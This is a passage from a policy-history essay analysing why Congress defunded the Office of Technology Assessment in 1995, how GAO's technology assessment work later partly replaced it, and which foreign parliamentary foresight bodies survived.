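Congress had four support agencies in 1995. That year it cut GAO's budget by about 15 per cent, kept those of CRS and CBO roughly level, and gave OTA only enough money to shut down. Many accounts of the closure explain why Republican leaders wanted to cut something but take their choice of OTA for granted, though that choice is harder to explain.

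### A symbolic saving

If Packard wanted to show that Congress would cut itself first, closing an agency was a better symbol than shrinking one. Few voters would have noticed that GAO had shrunk, but the closure of one of Congress's own offices was easy to understand. *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA* (Fairbrother, 2011) quotes Fazio, who had fought the closure, as calling OTA "a symbolically important entity to get rid of".

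Packard used such cuts to argue against deeper ones. In July 1996 another Republican, Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota, tried unsuccessfully to cut a further 1.9 per cent from the whole legislative branch. According to Gail Fineberg, who edited the Library of Congress's staff newspaper, Packard replied that Congress had cut itself by almost 12 per cent in two years and was "the model of cutting in the entire appropriating process".

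Closing OTA saved little money. According to the Congressional Record, Connie Mack told the Senate in July 1995 that GAO alone would lose $68 million that year. That was about three times OTA's whole budget. The bill also gave some agencies more money. Fazio had said that only the Library would get an increase, but Bill Orton, a Utah Democrat, pointed out that the Botanic Garden's budget would rise from $3 million to $10 million. The extra money was for construction, which Orton said the Architect of the Capitol had described as a low priority.

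OTA's defenders thought closing it would cost more than it saved. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, Fazio credited OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with saving $60 billion in spending on energy research. Even one per cent of that would be more than Congress ever spent on OTA. But Fazio did not show how much of the saving was due to OTA, and many agencies make such claims when their budgets are in danger.

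The symbolic explanation does not account for why Republican leaders rejected Houghton's compromise. Under that plan, Packard could truthfully have told voters that Congress had closed an agency, yet the leaders fought it in both chambers and then in conference. Either they wanted more than a symbol, or they did not think the work was worth $15 million a year.

### Gingrich and his party

Greenberg, in *Bring Back OTA*, attributed the closure to "political pique and boastful penny-pinching". The evidence for pique is fairly strong. Some Republicans still resented OTA's work on missile defence, and Rush Holt told Fairbrother that this was one reason for the closure. Fazio called Gingrich "the chief advocate for its elimination".

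Gingrich's opposition to OTA is easier to establish than his reasons for it. For *Remembering the Death of the Office of Technology Assessment*, Sekula searched the web for anything Gingrich had said about the office and found only reports from aides and associates. Besides the remark about liberal Democrats that Keiper recorded, the best evidence comes from the website Science Cheerleader (2010). Its founder, who had met Gingrich while researching OTA, wrote that he thought the office had become too politicised and too insignificant.

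Those two complaints are hard to reconcile, since an office that nobody listened to could not have done conservatives much harm. But a Speaker looking for savings could easily have disliked the office for both reasons.

Gingrich also had an alternative in mind. In a later video, according to the same article, he suggested that a few scientists advising Republicans and a few advising Democrats would be enough. Members would get answers quickly and would know whose side their advisers were on. But these advisers would have had the incentive Bimber described to take sides. Gingrich supported very large funding increases for the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, so general hostility to science does not explain his position well.

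Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, suspected that Gingrich "had his own ideas about what he wanted to do with science" and did not want anything that would conflict with them. Bob Palmer, the Democratic staff director of the House Science Committee, quoted Herdman in a letter about reviving the office (*Forum*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2001). Palmer added that Gingrich had centralized power in his own office, that Congress had cut professional committee staffs by a third, and that other sources of independent data, such as the U.S. Geological Survey, had also been proposed for elimination.

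Palmer's account implies that OTA was one victim of a wider attack on independent analysis, but it does not explain why the same leaders left CRS and CBO alone. Palmer was also a Democratic aide describing his opponents. Herdman was more cautious in his own letter to the magazine. He mentioned a belief in minimal government, perhaps a feeling that OTA was captive to the Democrats, and a genuine concern about the budget.

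In January 2006 Gingrich wrote to Houghton that he agreed about "the essential nature of the OTA" and wanted to find new ways to re-establish it. The letter, found in Holt's archives, appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Curious Letter from Newt Gingrich on OTA* (2019), which concludes that he had been against OTA, then briefly for it, then against it again. He may only have been polite to an old colleague. If he meant it, he objected in 1995 to OTA as it then existed rather than to the idea of such an office.

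### Counting the Republicans

The House vote of 22 June 1995 is a rough test of the partisan explanation. Republicans voted 198 to 31 against keeping OTA's work going, Democrats voted 189 to 5 in favour, and Bernie Sanders, the only independent, voted no. The Congressional Record lists the votes without members' parties, so these counts take the parties from the Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 4* (January 1996). Jimmy Hayes and Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, who left the Democrats between the two roll calls, are counted here as Democrats.

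In 1995, 97 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans voted to keep the office's work going. House Republicans had divided almost evenly in 1972 on whether to create the office. Personal ties to Houghton probably also explain some of the Republican support in 1995. Eight of the 31 Republicans in favour came from his state, New York, where most Republicans who voted sided with him. Only about one in ten Republicans from other states did.

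The wide split shows that party mattered a great deal, but it does not show that Republicans had a grievance against OTA. They would have voted in much the same way if they simply wanted a smaller government or trusted their leaders. The grievance theory also does not fit Stevens, Hatch and Weldon well. They had the best reasons for a grudge after the dispute over missile defence, but all three took OTA's side in 1995.

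First-term Republicans were much more hostile. Palmer wrote that only two of the 74 supported OTA in the first House vote. They had been in Congress for less than six months, so hardly any could have had a bad experience with the office. Palmer thought they had followed Gingrich and Walker. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican and also an early opponent, later admitted that he had been "rather dimwitted on science" at the time.

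A grievance among some of the leaders, with deference or indifference among the rest, fits this pattern better than a party-wide grudge. ProPublica's *House Vote 417* records that Republicans voted 227 to 1 for the legislative branch bill as a whole, so nearly all of the 31 who defied the Speaker over OTA were otherwise content with his changes to Congress's budget.

### Did the other agencies do the same work?

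Packard gave duplication as his main reason for closing OTA. "We have several agencies that are doing very much the same thing," he told the House, in a speech the Congressional Research Service (CRS) quotes. CRS had a science division, the General Accounting Office had its own scientists, and Congress could also go to the National Academy of Sciences or hire a contractor. Packard admitted that OTA did good work and had solid professionals, but he thought they could do the same job elsewhere and that the office had spread into subjects beyond science.

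Republicans were not the first to complain that OTA duplicated the work of its sister agencies. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democrat, passed on his colleagues' doubts about OTA, including that it often repeated what the other three agencies had already done. A House subcommittee had examined the question the year before and concluded that no other legislative body could duplicate OTA's work.

Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, answered the duplication argument in the Senate on 11 July 1995. He said that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, that CRS was busy answering members' requests, and that CBO supplied budget figures. All three were likely to face smaller budgets, more work or both, he argued, so they would struggle to add studies as specialised as OTA's. Inouye was a little unfair to GAO, which had some scientific staff. But Packard had shown only that the other agencies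 employed people who knew science, not that any of them carried out two-year studies of a technology's effects with outside panels and a list of options.

In 2006, Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon made the same case about bodies outside Congress. The National Academies bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, he wrote, but many members of Congress do not want anyone to tell them what to do. They want to know their options and the drawbacks of each. Universities produce good research, but seldom when Congress needs it or in a form that an overworked generalist can use. Members also have to wonder whether an outside author has an undisclosed agenda.

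Fazio argued that if Congress hired contractors, a cheap study might come from an organisation with an interest in the answer. Even if Congress paid enough for a good study, he said, the contractor's staff would not be there years later to testify or help draft a bill.

The House and Senate appropriations committees both wanted OTA closed, but they disagreed about whether it was like its sister agencies. The House committee thought other agencies could easily do OTA's work, and wrote that CRS or GAO should take over any functions Congress had to keep. The Senate committee rejected moving them to CRS, the most obvious candidate. It found the two agencies' purposes, methods and management "quite different", and thought a merger would do CRS substantial harm. CRS's unsuitability for the work was part of the reason the Senate committee wanted OTA closed.

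Mack used "duplication" in yet another sense, telling the Senate that OTA overlapped with outside sources and that Congress could "turn to America" for information without spending $23 million a year. He noted correctly that the computer had come about without OTA's help, but OTA's job was to tell Congress how computers might affect jobs or privacy, not to invent them. His better example was an OTA report on estimates of national health spending under health reform, which does sound closer to CBO's work than to technology assessment.

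If Congress had believed that OTA's work was necessary and that others could do it, it would probably have given one of them more money or staff. The conferees instead took Houghton's $15 million out of the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, according to an analysis that CRS cites, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. That could mean the Academies were a poor substitute, or that Congress did not much miss OTA.

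Duplication is also a poor guide to which agency to close. If OTA and the science division of CRS overlapped, Congress could have closed either one. To explain why it kept CRS, we need to know which one its members relied on.

### Who would miss it?

Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. She relies on a test from the policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Roughly, it must bear on a decision that somebody is about to make, rest on sound evidence, and come from a process that the different sides accept as fair. In a 2003 paper they added that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others.

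Goldman thinks OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. The panels and reviews that made a report credible also delayed it, and a report without recommendations was less useful to a member of Congress who wanted an argument for next week's debate.

Harry Reid, the Democrat who called OTA a luxury, gave her theory its best support in the Senate debate. He had no obvious quarrel with the office, which had worked for him and, he said, did fine work. But senators' staffs did not depend on it. They needed help with requests from constituents and members, and for that, he said, "Our staffs depend on the Congressional Research Service."

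Walker similarly wrote in his 2001 letter that OTA's client was Congress and "that client was not satisfied". LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?*, which proposes a different kind of office, says that OTA served its board more than Congress as a whole. This probably understates whom OTA served, since committees whose leaders never sat on the board also got reports, but all these critics agree that most members of Congress had little to do with OTA.

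The rules could keep OTA out of an important decision, as an exchange between Mack and Hollings shows. Mack complained that OTA had never reported on the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the biggest scientific questions Congress had faced in years. Hollings replied that committees had to ask for a study first, and that the chairmen already favoured the collider and "did not want that study".

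Hollings's explanation cleared OTA's staff of blame, but it was a damaging admission about the office. If he was right, a chairman who wanted to build something expensive could keep OTA from studying it by not asking. He overstated the rule slightly, because OTA's board could also start a study itself, though it evidently did not in this case.

OTA's supporters could point to plenty of demand from committees. Fazio said that it had issued 21 major reports in the previous year and that members of both parties had jointly requested 85 per cent of them. Weldon and John Spratt, the senior Republican and Democrat on a military research subcommittee, wrote to colleagues that they had drawn on OTA's work on terrorism after the Oklahoma City bombing and could not get such work from the other agencies. A few dozen members and their aides found OTA very useful, while most of the other 500 or so could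 do without it.

It is less clear that unfamiliarity decided the vote. Even if all 31 Republicans who supported OTA's work on 22 June had served in earlier Congresses, they would have been only about a fifth of the Republicans who had. The rest had had at least two years to get to know the office and still voted against it. Nearly every Democrat voted for it, including many who had probably rarely opened one of its reports. Low demand explains why members were willing to let OTA go, but party leaders seem to have determined which members voted against it.

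### Neutral, respected and alone

Bimber's explanation resembles Goldman's but puts more weight on politics. He argues that because OTA refused to take sides, neither party had a strong reason to fight for it, though both had reason to respect it. Cato Unbound quotes his judgement that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Kunkle wrote in 1995 that an office that avoids controversy to protect its reputation for fairness "risks becoming invisible".

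In a letter to Issues in Science and Technology, David Guston of Rutgers University warned of the same danger for the small technology assessment units that survived in federal agencies. If they worked in obscurity, he wrote, they might never develop a broad constituency to defend them from political attack.

OTA had distinguished admirers. Fazio's list included the president of Lockheed Martin, the astronaut Sally Ride, a former vice chairman of General Motors, and Edward David, Nixon's once sceptical science adviser. But none of them needed OTA to run a company or a laboratory, and few members of Congress probably worried about losing votes by closing it.

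The Cato Unbound essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party. That is doubtful, because House Democrats supported OTA by 189 votes to 5 in 1995 but had just lost their majority. An openly Democratic OTA would have been an even easier target for Gingrich, and would probably have lost the support of the Republicans Houghton, Weldon and Hatch.

Neutrality alone also cannot explain why OTA closed and the others survived, since CRS and CBO, too, had to serve both parties without taking sides. Bimber's remark about formal institutions is more useful, because CBO had something that OTA lacked.

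### What Congress needed from CBO, CRS and GAO

Immediately after the House voted on OTA on 22 June, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered an amendment to give CBO another $1.1 million. In March President Clinton had signed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which was meant to discourage Congress from imposing costs on state and local governments without paying for them. The Act required CBO to estimate whether a bill would cost those governments more than $50 million. If it would, a member could raise a point of order, a formal objection under House rules.

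Without the estimates, there was no way to enforce the law. Thomas Davis, a Virginia Republican, told the House that it would "have no teeth". Clinger reminded members that 390 of them had voted for the law a few months before. Fazio opposed the amendment because of where the money came from, but he thought CBO needed even more, at least $2.5 million. None of the speakers suggested that GAO or a university could produce the estimates instead.

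To pay for them, Clinger took $1.165 million from the Library of Congress, mainly from its American Folklife Center, which kept recordings of songs, stories and Native American music. The centre had only about a dozen staff, but it had supporters. Spratt told the House that he had once voted against it because he thought it concerned the bandleader Lawrence Welk's homestead, and had returned to his office to find a telephone call from a constituent who chaired its board. He said he was now "a believer" in the centre.

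The House voted 260 to 159 for Clinger's amendment, which took money from the Library for CBO. Roughly nine in ten of the Republicans who had just voted against OTA supported the amendment, although Packard had urged them half an hour earlier to protect the Library from Houghton's. Packard himself voted against both. Clinger wanted only about a fourteenth as much from the Library as Houghton had, so the two votes are not perfectly comparable. But they suggest that concern for the Library was not most Republicans' main reason for opposing OTA, and that they would pay for analysis when one of their own laws depended on it.

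The Congressional Research Service (CRS) helped members with more routine work, and closing it would have immediately added to the workload of every office in Congress. Fineberg reported that the House voted to raise CRS's budget by 4 per cent for 1997, to $62.6 million, and left the Congressional Budget Office's at $24.3 million.

GAO did much worse. Mack told the Senate that its staff would fall from 5,150 in 1993 to 3,865, and that its budget would drop by a quarter over two years. He said that its head, Charles Bowsher, "was not happy" but had worked out with the senators how to make the cuts. For 1997 the House voted to cut GAO by another 11 per cent. Republicans plainly had little affection for the agency, but they still needed someone to audit federal spending, especially when they were trying to reduce it, and an organisation of that size could lose a quarter of its people and carry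 on.

OTA had no such protection. No rule stopped a bill from going forward without a technology assessment, and most members' offices could work normally without OTA's reports. Republican leaders wanted to close something as a symbolic saving, and OTA's small size made it convenient. Low demand best explains why they could choose OTA rather than CRS or CBO, because few of their own members would lose anything they used every week.

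Distrust is the most likely reason they refused to keep two-thirds of the work inside CRS, which low demand does not explain. Gingrich, Walker and some of their colleagues thought the office was too liberal, too slow or not useful enough, and surviving records do not show which mattered most to the Speaker. In public, they most often said that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere, but the Senate committee's own report contradicted this. If Congress had required an OTA report before it could vote on certain kinds of bills, as it had just required estimates from CBO, Packard would at least have had to find somebody else to write the reports.

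## What replaced it, and why have attempts to revive it failed?

Congress never created another agency like OTA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gradually took on part of the work, while the House repeatedly voted against restarting OTA. As GAO did more, opponents of a revival found it easier to argue that Congress already had what it needed.

### What a restart would take

Congress could restart OTA under the 1972 Act, which is still law, mainly by appropriating money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the remaining steps would be for congressional leaders to appoint a new board, the board to choose a director, and the director to hire staff and find offices. Congress might also want to state explicitly that it meant to revive the office, because the 1995 spending law referred to OTA's "abolition".

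Congress has revived a dormant agency in this way before. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to federal agencies' procedures. It restarted the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million, and by fiscal 2019 was giving it $3.1 million a year.

In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 19 November, several think tanks and scholars asked congressional leaders for $20 million to give OTA an initial staff and an office. They thought Congress could at the same time consider a bill, introduced in October, to reform OTA.

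A restart without reform would bring back OTA's old weaknesses, including the rule that only committee chairmen, not ordinary members, could request studies. In September 2019 Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills that would have let any member request a study and let staff answer simple questions without going to the board, but neither became law.

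### Five votes in the House

Rush Holt of New Jersey made the first attempt to revive OTA in 2001, when he introduced a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill had 87 cosponsors from both parties but never received a hearing, and a similar bill he introduced in 2003 also failed.

In 2004 Holt proposed giving GAO an extra $30 million to set up a centre for technology assessment, instead of asking again for a separate office. He told the House that this would avoid "any new government agency or bureaucracy". Jim McDermott, a Washington Democrat, argued that members were spending billions on matters such as AIDS treatment and energy with little to guide them except each other's prejudices. The House rejected the amendment by 252 votes to 115, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004).

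Only Jack Kingston, the Georgia Republican who managed the bill, spoke against Holt's request for funding. He said that Congress could already call on the National Academies, 3,273 people at GAO and 729 at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and that it had "not suffered" from losing OTA. He also said the closure had saved $274 million. That is at least $27 million a year, so he must have assumed that OTA's last budget of about $22 million would have kept growing. His staff numbers were irrelevant because most of those people were not assessing technologies, and Holt wanted the money so that some of them could.

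Holt then went back to seeking money for OTA itself, but asked for much less. In 2011 and 2014 he proposed $2.5 million, about a ninth of the office's last budget. Takano proposed the same sum after Holt left Congress. Support grew over the five votes listed below.

| Year | Sponsor | Purpose | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Holt | $30 million for a centre in GAO | 115 | 252 | 31% |
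| 2014 | Holt | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 164 | 248 | 40% |
| 2016 | Takano | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 179 | 223 | 45% |
| 2017 | Takano | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 191 | 236 | 45% |
| 2018 | Takano | $2.5 million to restart OTA | 195 | 217 | 47% |

All these amendments took the money from another part of Congress's budget, usually an account for running or repairing its buildings. So, as with the Library of Congress in 1995, a member could vote no without having an opinion about OTA. Kingston, for instance, spent part of his speech on how the cut would affect the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the buildings, and the government's printers.

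Hearings with technology executives humiliated Congress in 2018 but changed few votes on OTA that year. In one hearing, Orrin Hatch, once a member of OTA's board, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook survived without charging its users. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. A 2023 Washington Monthly article argued that the embarrassment pushed Congress to act. Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* reported that the House divided largely on party lines in the 2018 vote, and Takano's side gained only four votes on the year before.

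Republican opposition does not seem to fully explain the failures, although Republicans controlled the House for all five votes. Democrats held the House from 2007 to 2010, and CRS's list of revival attempts includes no House bill or amendment from those years. It lists only an attempt by Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, who in 2007 put $25 million a year for OTA into an energy bill that never left committee. The Senate Appropriations Committee, also under Democratic control, wrote that year that it had decided against a separate office "owing to budget constraints". Congress instead gave GAO $2.5 million for technology assessments.

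Democrats were evidently willing to vote for OTA when a colleague proposed it, but they did not make it a priority when they could set the agenda. This fits the explanation that OTA closed because too few members relied on it. By 2007 most members had never used the office, and demand for it probably did not grow while it was closed.

### GAO starts small

GAO's first technology assessment was a pilot. In 2001 House and Senate negotiators told the agency to spend up to $500,000 on one study, about as much as a full OTA assessment had typically cost in direct expenses. They did not choose a subject. Three senators asked about technologies for border control, and after talking to congressional staff GAO settled on biometrics, which identify people by features such as fingerprints. It followed its usual audit procedures and had the National Academies convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts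 advised it on the technology and its implications for privacy and civil liberties.

The report came out in November 2002, five months after the negotiators' deadline. Congress was pleased with it but was slow to pay for more. A Senate committee recommended $1 million for three further studies, but the final law omitted the recommendation. GAO carried out its second assessment, on cybersecurity, without dedicated funding. In 2004 a Senate committee limited future assessments to those that the leaders of both chambers supported.

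GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. It published none between a 2005 report on wildfires and a 2010 report on explosives detection, and none in the three years after 2011. By comparison, Vic Fazio counted 21 major OTA reports in a single year.

Congress also never passed a law for GAO's technology assessments like the Act that governed OTA. A 2004 Senate bill would have done so, with an advisory panel and $2 million a year, but it died in committee. Congress instead guided the work through the reports that accompany its yearly spending bills. A committee can rewrite such guidance every year or leave it out, as happened from fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2014. This arrangement let GAO begin without a fight over a new agency, but gave it little reason to hire specialists for work that might lose support the next year.

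### Three decisions in 2019

In September 2018 Congress told GAO to plan a larger and more prominent office for technology assessment. GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. The team began with 49 people and planned to reach 70 by that autumn and eventually as many as 140, depending on how much work Congress requested. In February Gene Dodaro, GAO's head, told appropriators that the agency was ready for the extra work and had recently saved an estimated $124 for every dollar it spent. An auditor can produce such figures by adding up the cuts and repayments that follow its reports. OTA's defenders never had a figure as convincing, because the value of a warning is much harder to estimate in dollars.

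Meanwhile Democrats had won back the House, and in May its Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $6 million to reopen OTA. Tim Ryan, the Ohio Democrat in charge of the bill, said that Congress needed the expertise to make better policy. Jaime Herrera Beutler of Washington, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, complained of "adding, adding, adding" to government and wanted to wait for a study Congress had already ordered. Cahlink (2019) reports both positions in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, and also asked OTA's old opponents for their views.

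Newt Gingrich had not changed his mind. He told Cahlink that OTA had given "inadequate and often bad advice" and that any member could simply call a Nobel Prize winner. A laureate might answer a member's questions, but would be unlikely to spend two years comparing policies for a committee. Robert Walker had a better argument. He recalled an OTA energy report from the early 1990s that contained better options than the major energy bill Congress had just passed, but arrived about six months too late to improve it.

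Other Republicans still held the missile defence dispute against OTA. Bill Posey of Florida told appropriators that the office had endangered national security by revealing sensitive information and had published biased studies. The Heritage Foundation had made the security charge in 1984 but could not prove it.

Some conservatives outside Congress had changed their minds about OTA. As a young man at the libertarian Cato Institute, Jerry Taylor had worked on plans to dismantle agencies such as OTA, but he had since joined a coalition to bring it back. He said conservatives had been "out gunning for it" because they disliked experts who disagreed with their sometimes "dodgy ideas".

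The $6 million never came to a vote of the whole House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, an account of that year's spending bills, the committee approved the bill by 28 votes to 22. House leaders planned to combine it with four others but dropped it from the package because of a dispute over members' pay, which rises automatically unless Congress blocks the increase. The House passed the rest of the package on 19 June. CRS's history of OTA mistakenly describes the $6 million as part of a "House-passed" bill. The final law, in December, contained nothing for OTA.

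The effort to revive OTA got further in 2019 than in any year since the closure, but it stalled over something unrelated to technology assessment. House leaders could have brought the bill back later that summer if they had cared enough about it. The stall also meant that OTA's supporters went into negotiations with the Senate without a House vote behind them, whereas in 1995 the House had voted for Houghton's amendment.

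### The study that left out OTA

The study Herrera Beutler was waiting for came from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise on how government works. Congress had asked it what scientific advice members already received, whether they needed a separate body, and whether such a body would duplicate what they had.

The academy reported in October 2019 that Congress needed more expertise but had less capacity to use it. Committee staff numbers had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings by 63 per cent between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16. Members' offices were spending more time answering constituents. On this evidence, better reports would not be enough, because fewer people in Congress had time to read them.

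The academy therefore recommended that GAO expand its new team and adapt its procedures to technology assessment, and that CRS answer more questions at short notice. It also recommended that Congress create a small office under a science and technology adviser. The adviser would help committees recruit scientists, look for developments that might matter later, and produce short reports on them. A council of the adviser, CRS, GAO and the National Academies would try to prevent duplication.

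It did not evaluate bringing back OTA. Its panel thought Congress had shown over two decades that it wanted GAO to do technology assessment. Michael McCord, a panel member, told the House Science Committee that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". He doubted support for a new office would last.

McCord's doubt was reasonable, since an office without settled support could easily close again. But Congress had asked whether it needed a separate body, and the academy cited Congress's past reluctance as a reason not to examine OTA, the best-known example. Members undecided about OTA had a study that recommended GAO without comparing the two. The advocacy groups Lincoln Network and Demand Progress called for further analysis of a modernised OTA, and complained that the academy had not explained how its proposed adviser would choose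 topics or who would oversee the office.

At a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 5 December 2019, published as *Experts Needed* (2020), the committee's chair, Texas Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson, asked witnesses to set aside "what is politically expedient" and say whether Congress should modernise OTA or give GAO more to do. She thought GAO was still "far from filling the gap". Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, had been in the House when OTA closed. He thought OTA's admirers saw the past through "rose colored glasses", and that Congress should ask what would serve members best now.

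Fifteen days later, the spending law settled the matter for that year. Zach Graves, who had campaigned for OTA's return, told Washington Monthly that Congress had chosen "the path of least resistance". Members could fund better scientific advice through an agency they already trusted, without reopening the argument about missile defence.

### How far does GAO's work replace OTA's?

By 2023 the team had 150 full-time employees, about as many as OTA in its last years, but not all of them did OTA's kind of work. The team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides to estimating costs and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods.

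It has published much more than GAO did before 2019. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), presented by GAO's acting head in April 2026, lists 44 technology assessments, finished or under way, since 2019. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title. Five of these cover its use in a particular field, such as drug development, medical diagnosis or cybersecurity. The other three are about generative AI, which produces text and images, and cover how developers train it, how companies sell it, and how it affects people and the environment. GAO published the last of these in 2025.

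GAO has also tried to avoid OTA's reputation for lateness. It produces two-page "spotlights" that a member can carry into a debate. In 2025 it also began a series of papers on technologies that might become important. These papers come closest to the early warning that OTA's founders wanted. The first covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics, and the second, in April 2026, covered brain implants, general-purpose robots and ways of clearing debris from orbit.

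GAO is best at questions that resemble an audit. In 2021 the team examined a Department of Homeland Security system meant to detect biological attacks by applying machine learning to data from air sensors. It found that the sensors' limits could cause even more false alarms than the existing system produced, and the department withdrew the project. OTA had done similar work, but GAO had the advantage of knowing how to examine a department's programme from the inside and what to ask about its costs.

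The team did less well on semiconductors. In 2022, when Congress was working on the CHIPS and Science Act to increase American chip production, it compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees. The 39-page report that followed mostly summarised options from other sources and the opinions of unnamed experts. One such opinion was that companies were "better positioned" than government to regulate the supply chain, but readers could not check whether the people who held it worked for those companies. OTA's advisory panels might not have given better advice, but OTA published their members' names. John Neumann, the team's director, said its influence on the law was probably limited.

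Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, told Washington Monthly he feared that "the culture of the GAO creeps into its technology assessments". Auditors compare a programme with its own targets, and have little practice at judging a technology that has no programme yet. GAO consults outside experts, but in 2023 it did not let them write reports jointly with its staff, as OTA did, and it did not have its studies formally peer-reviewed. However, its assessments now offer policy options, which earlier critics had found lacking.

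GAO also has no equivalent of OTA's board. Graves and Daniel Schuman of Demand Progress proposed one for the technology team, but Tim Persons, the team's former co-director, thought GAO was unlikely to accept it because GAO highly values its independence. That independence makes sense for an auditor, since members of Congress might use a board to protect programmes they liked. But OTA's board gave its studies some political protection and gave a dozen members a personal interest in the office.

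GAO has a partial substitute. About half of its current work is studies that Congress has required by law or in committee reports, which Brown describes as bipartisan by nature. GAO also works for the senior minority members of committees, who had to go through the chairman at OTA, so the party out of power is better served. But at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources go to requests and mandates of all kinds, which leaves little for subjects that nobody in Congress has thought of yet, a problem OTA also had by the 1990s.

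On balance, GAO has replaced much of OTA's published output but less of its way of working. A member who wants a clear account of a technology can probably get one sooner than in 1990, but no office is set up to give a committee a two-year study of a divisive subject, with rival interests criticising the drafts and analysts still available to help write the bill. The signatories of the 2026 letter went further and said that GAO's "culture, focus, and mission" would prevent it from ever filling the role. They wanted money for OTA, so they had reason to put it strongly, and the new trend papers suggest that GAO can change, though slowly.

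### An auditor in trouble

A place inside GAO seemed safer than independence, because Congress would have to dismantle its own auditor to get rid of the technology team. But in 2025 some House members tried to cut GAO's budget nearly in half, a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax reported. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Dodaro warned that the agency would immediately lose at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of its staff, and that the cut would reverse the effort to build scientific expertise.

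The quarrel was over budget law, not technology assessment. GAO had accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replied that an arm of Congress had no authority over it. House members also wanted to stop GAO from suing to release money the president had withheld. The Senate rejected the cut, but GAO's appropriation stayed at $811.9 million for fiscal 2026 while its costs rose. Its staff fell from 3,556 in fiscal 2025 to 3,353 the next year, and Brown expected 3,210 in fiscal 2027 even if Congress gave her the $860 million she asked for.

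In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee again proposed cutting GAO's budget, this time by 25 per cent, and limiting its lawsuits. Senate Republicans released a draft in November that gave GAO the full $860 million and did not limit its power to sue (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The Senate largely prevailed in the bill that negotiators released on 8 December, which gave GAO $861 million, about $250 million more than the House committee's version (Nehls 2026, *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*). Nehls's summary of the bill mentions no money for OTA.

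GAO has had no permanent head since Dodaro retired in 2025. The negotiators gave Congress the choice of the Librarian of Congress but left the president to nominate the head of GAO, and Nehls writes that the White House is intent on installing its own candidate. The technology team would be vulnerable under a new head because it has relied on committee reports instead of a law of its own. A head who wanted to spend less on it could move its scientists to other audits without closing the team, and few members of Congress would notice until they asked for a study.

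## Which other public foresight bodies have survived, and which were closed?

British and German politicians studied OTA while it was still open and set up their own smaller bodies, which have lasted longer than OTA did. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised the British Parliament since 1989. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) has advised the lower house of the German parliament since 1990. Similar bodies in Denmark and Flanders lost their public role around 2012. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military trends, closed in March 2025 and reopened that October with less money.

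| Body | Who is in charge | Who pays | Who can ask for work | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1974–1995 | A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party | Congress, year by year | Committee chairmen, the board, the director | Books that took about two years |
| POST, since 1989 | A board of members of Parliament, scientists and officials | Donors at first, then Parliament | Anyone can suggest a topic; the board decides | Four-page notes |
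| TAB, since 1990 | A Bundestag committee, with a research institute as employer | The Bundestag, under a five-year contract | Any committee or parliamentary party | Long studies, and short ones for urgent needs |
| Office of Net Assessment, since 1973 | The secretary of defense | The Pentagon | The secretary and his deputy | Studies looking 20 to 30 years ahead |

### Britain's trial on donated money

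Three members of Parliament visited OTA in Washington in the mid-1980s and came back wanting a similar office. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, thought it a very good idea but refused to pay for it, according to Michael Clark, a Conservative who later chaired POST's board. He told the House of Commons, as recorded in its official report, Hansard (2000), that she had said industry and universities would find the money if the idea was so good, and had then taken out her cheque book and given the members the first £100.

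Supporters raised more than £170,000 over the next two years, enough for three or four researchers. Donors also provided office space, and scientists helped to write the briefings, according to an LSE history of science advice in Parliament. POST was a charity outside Parliament for its first three years, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of European technology assessment bodies.

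Before deciding whether to take over POST, a Commons committee sent questionnaires to every member and every select committee to gauge demand for it (the minister describes the exercise in Hansard (1991)). OTA's directors also surveyed committees, but only after Congress had funded the office for several years, and they did not ask the ordinary members whose votes OTA would need in 1995.

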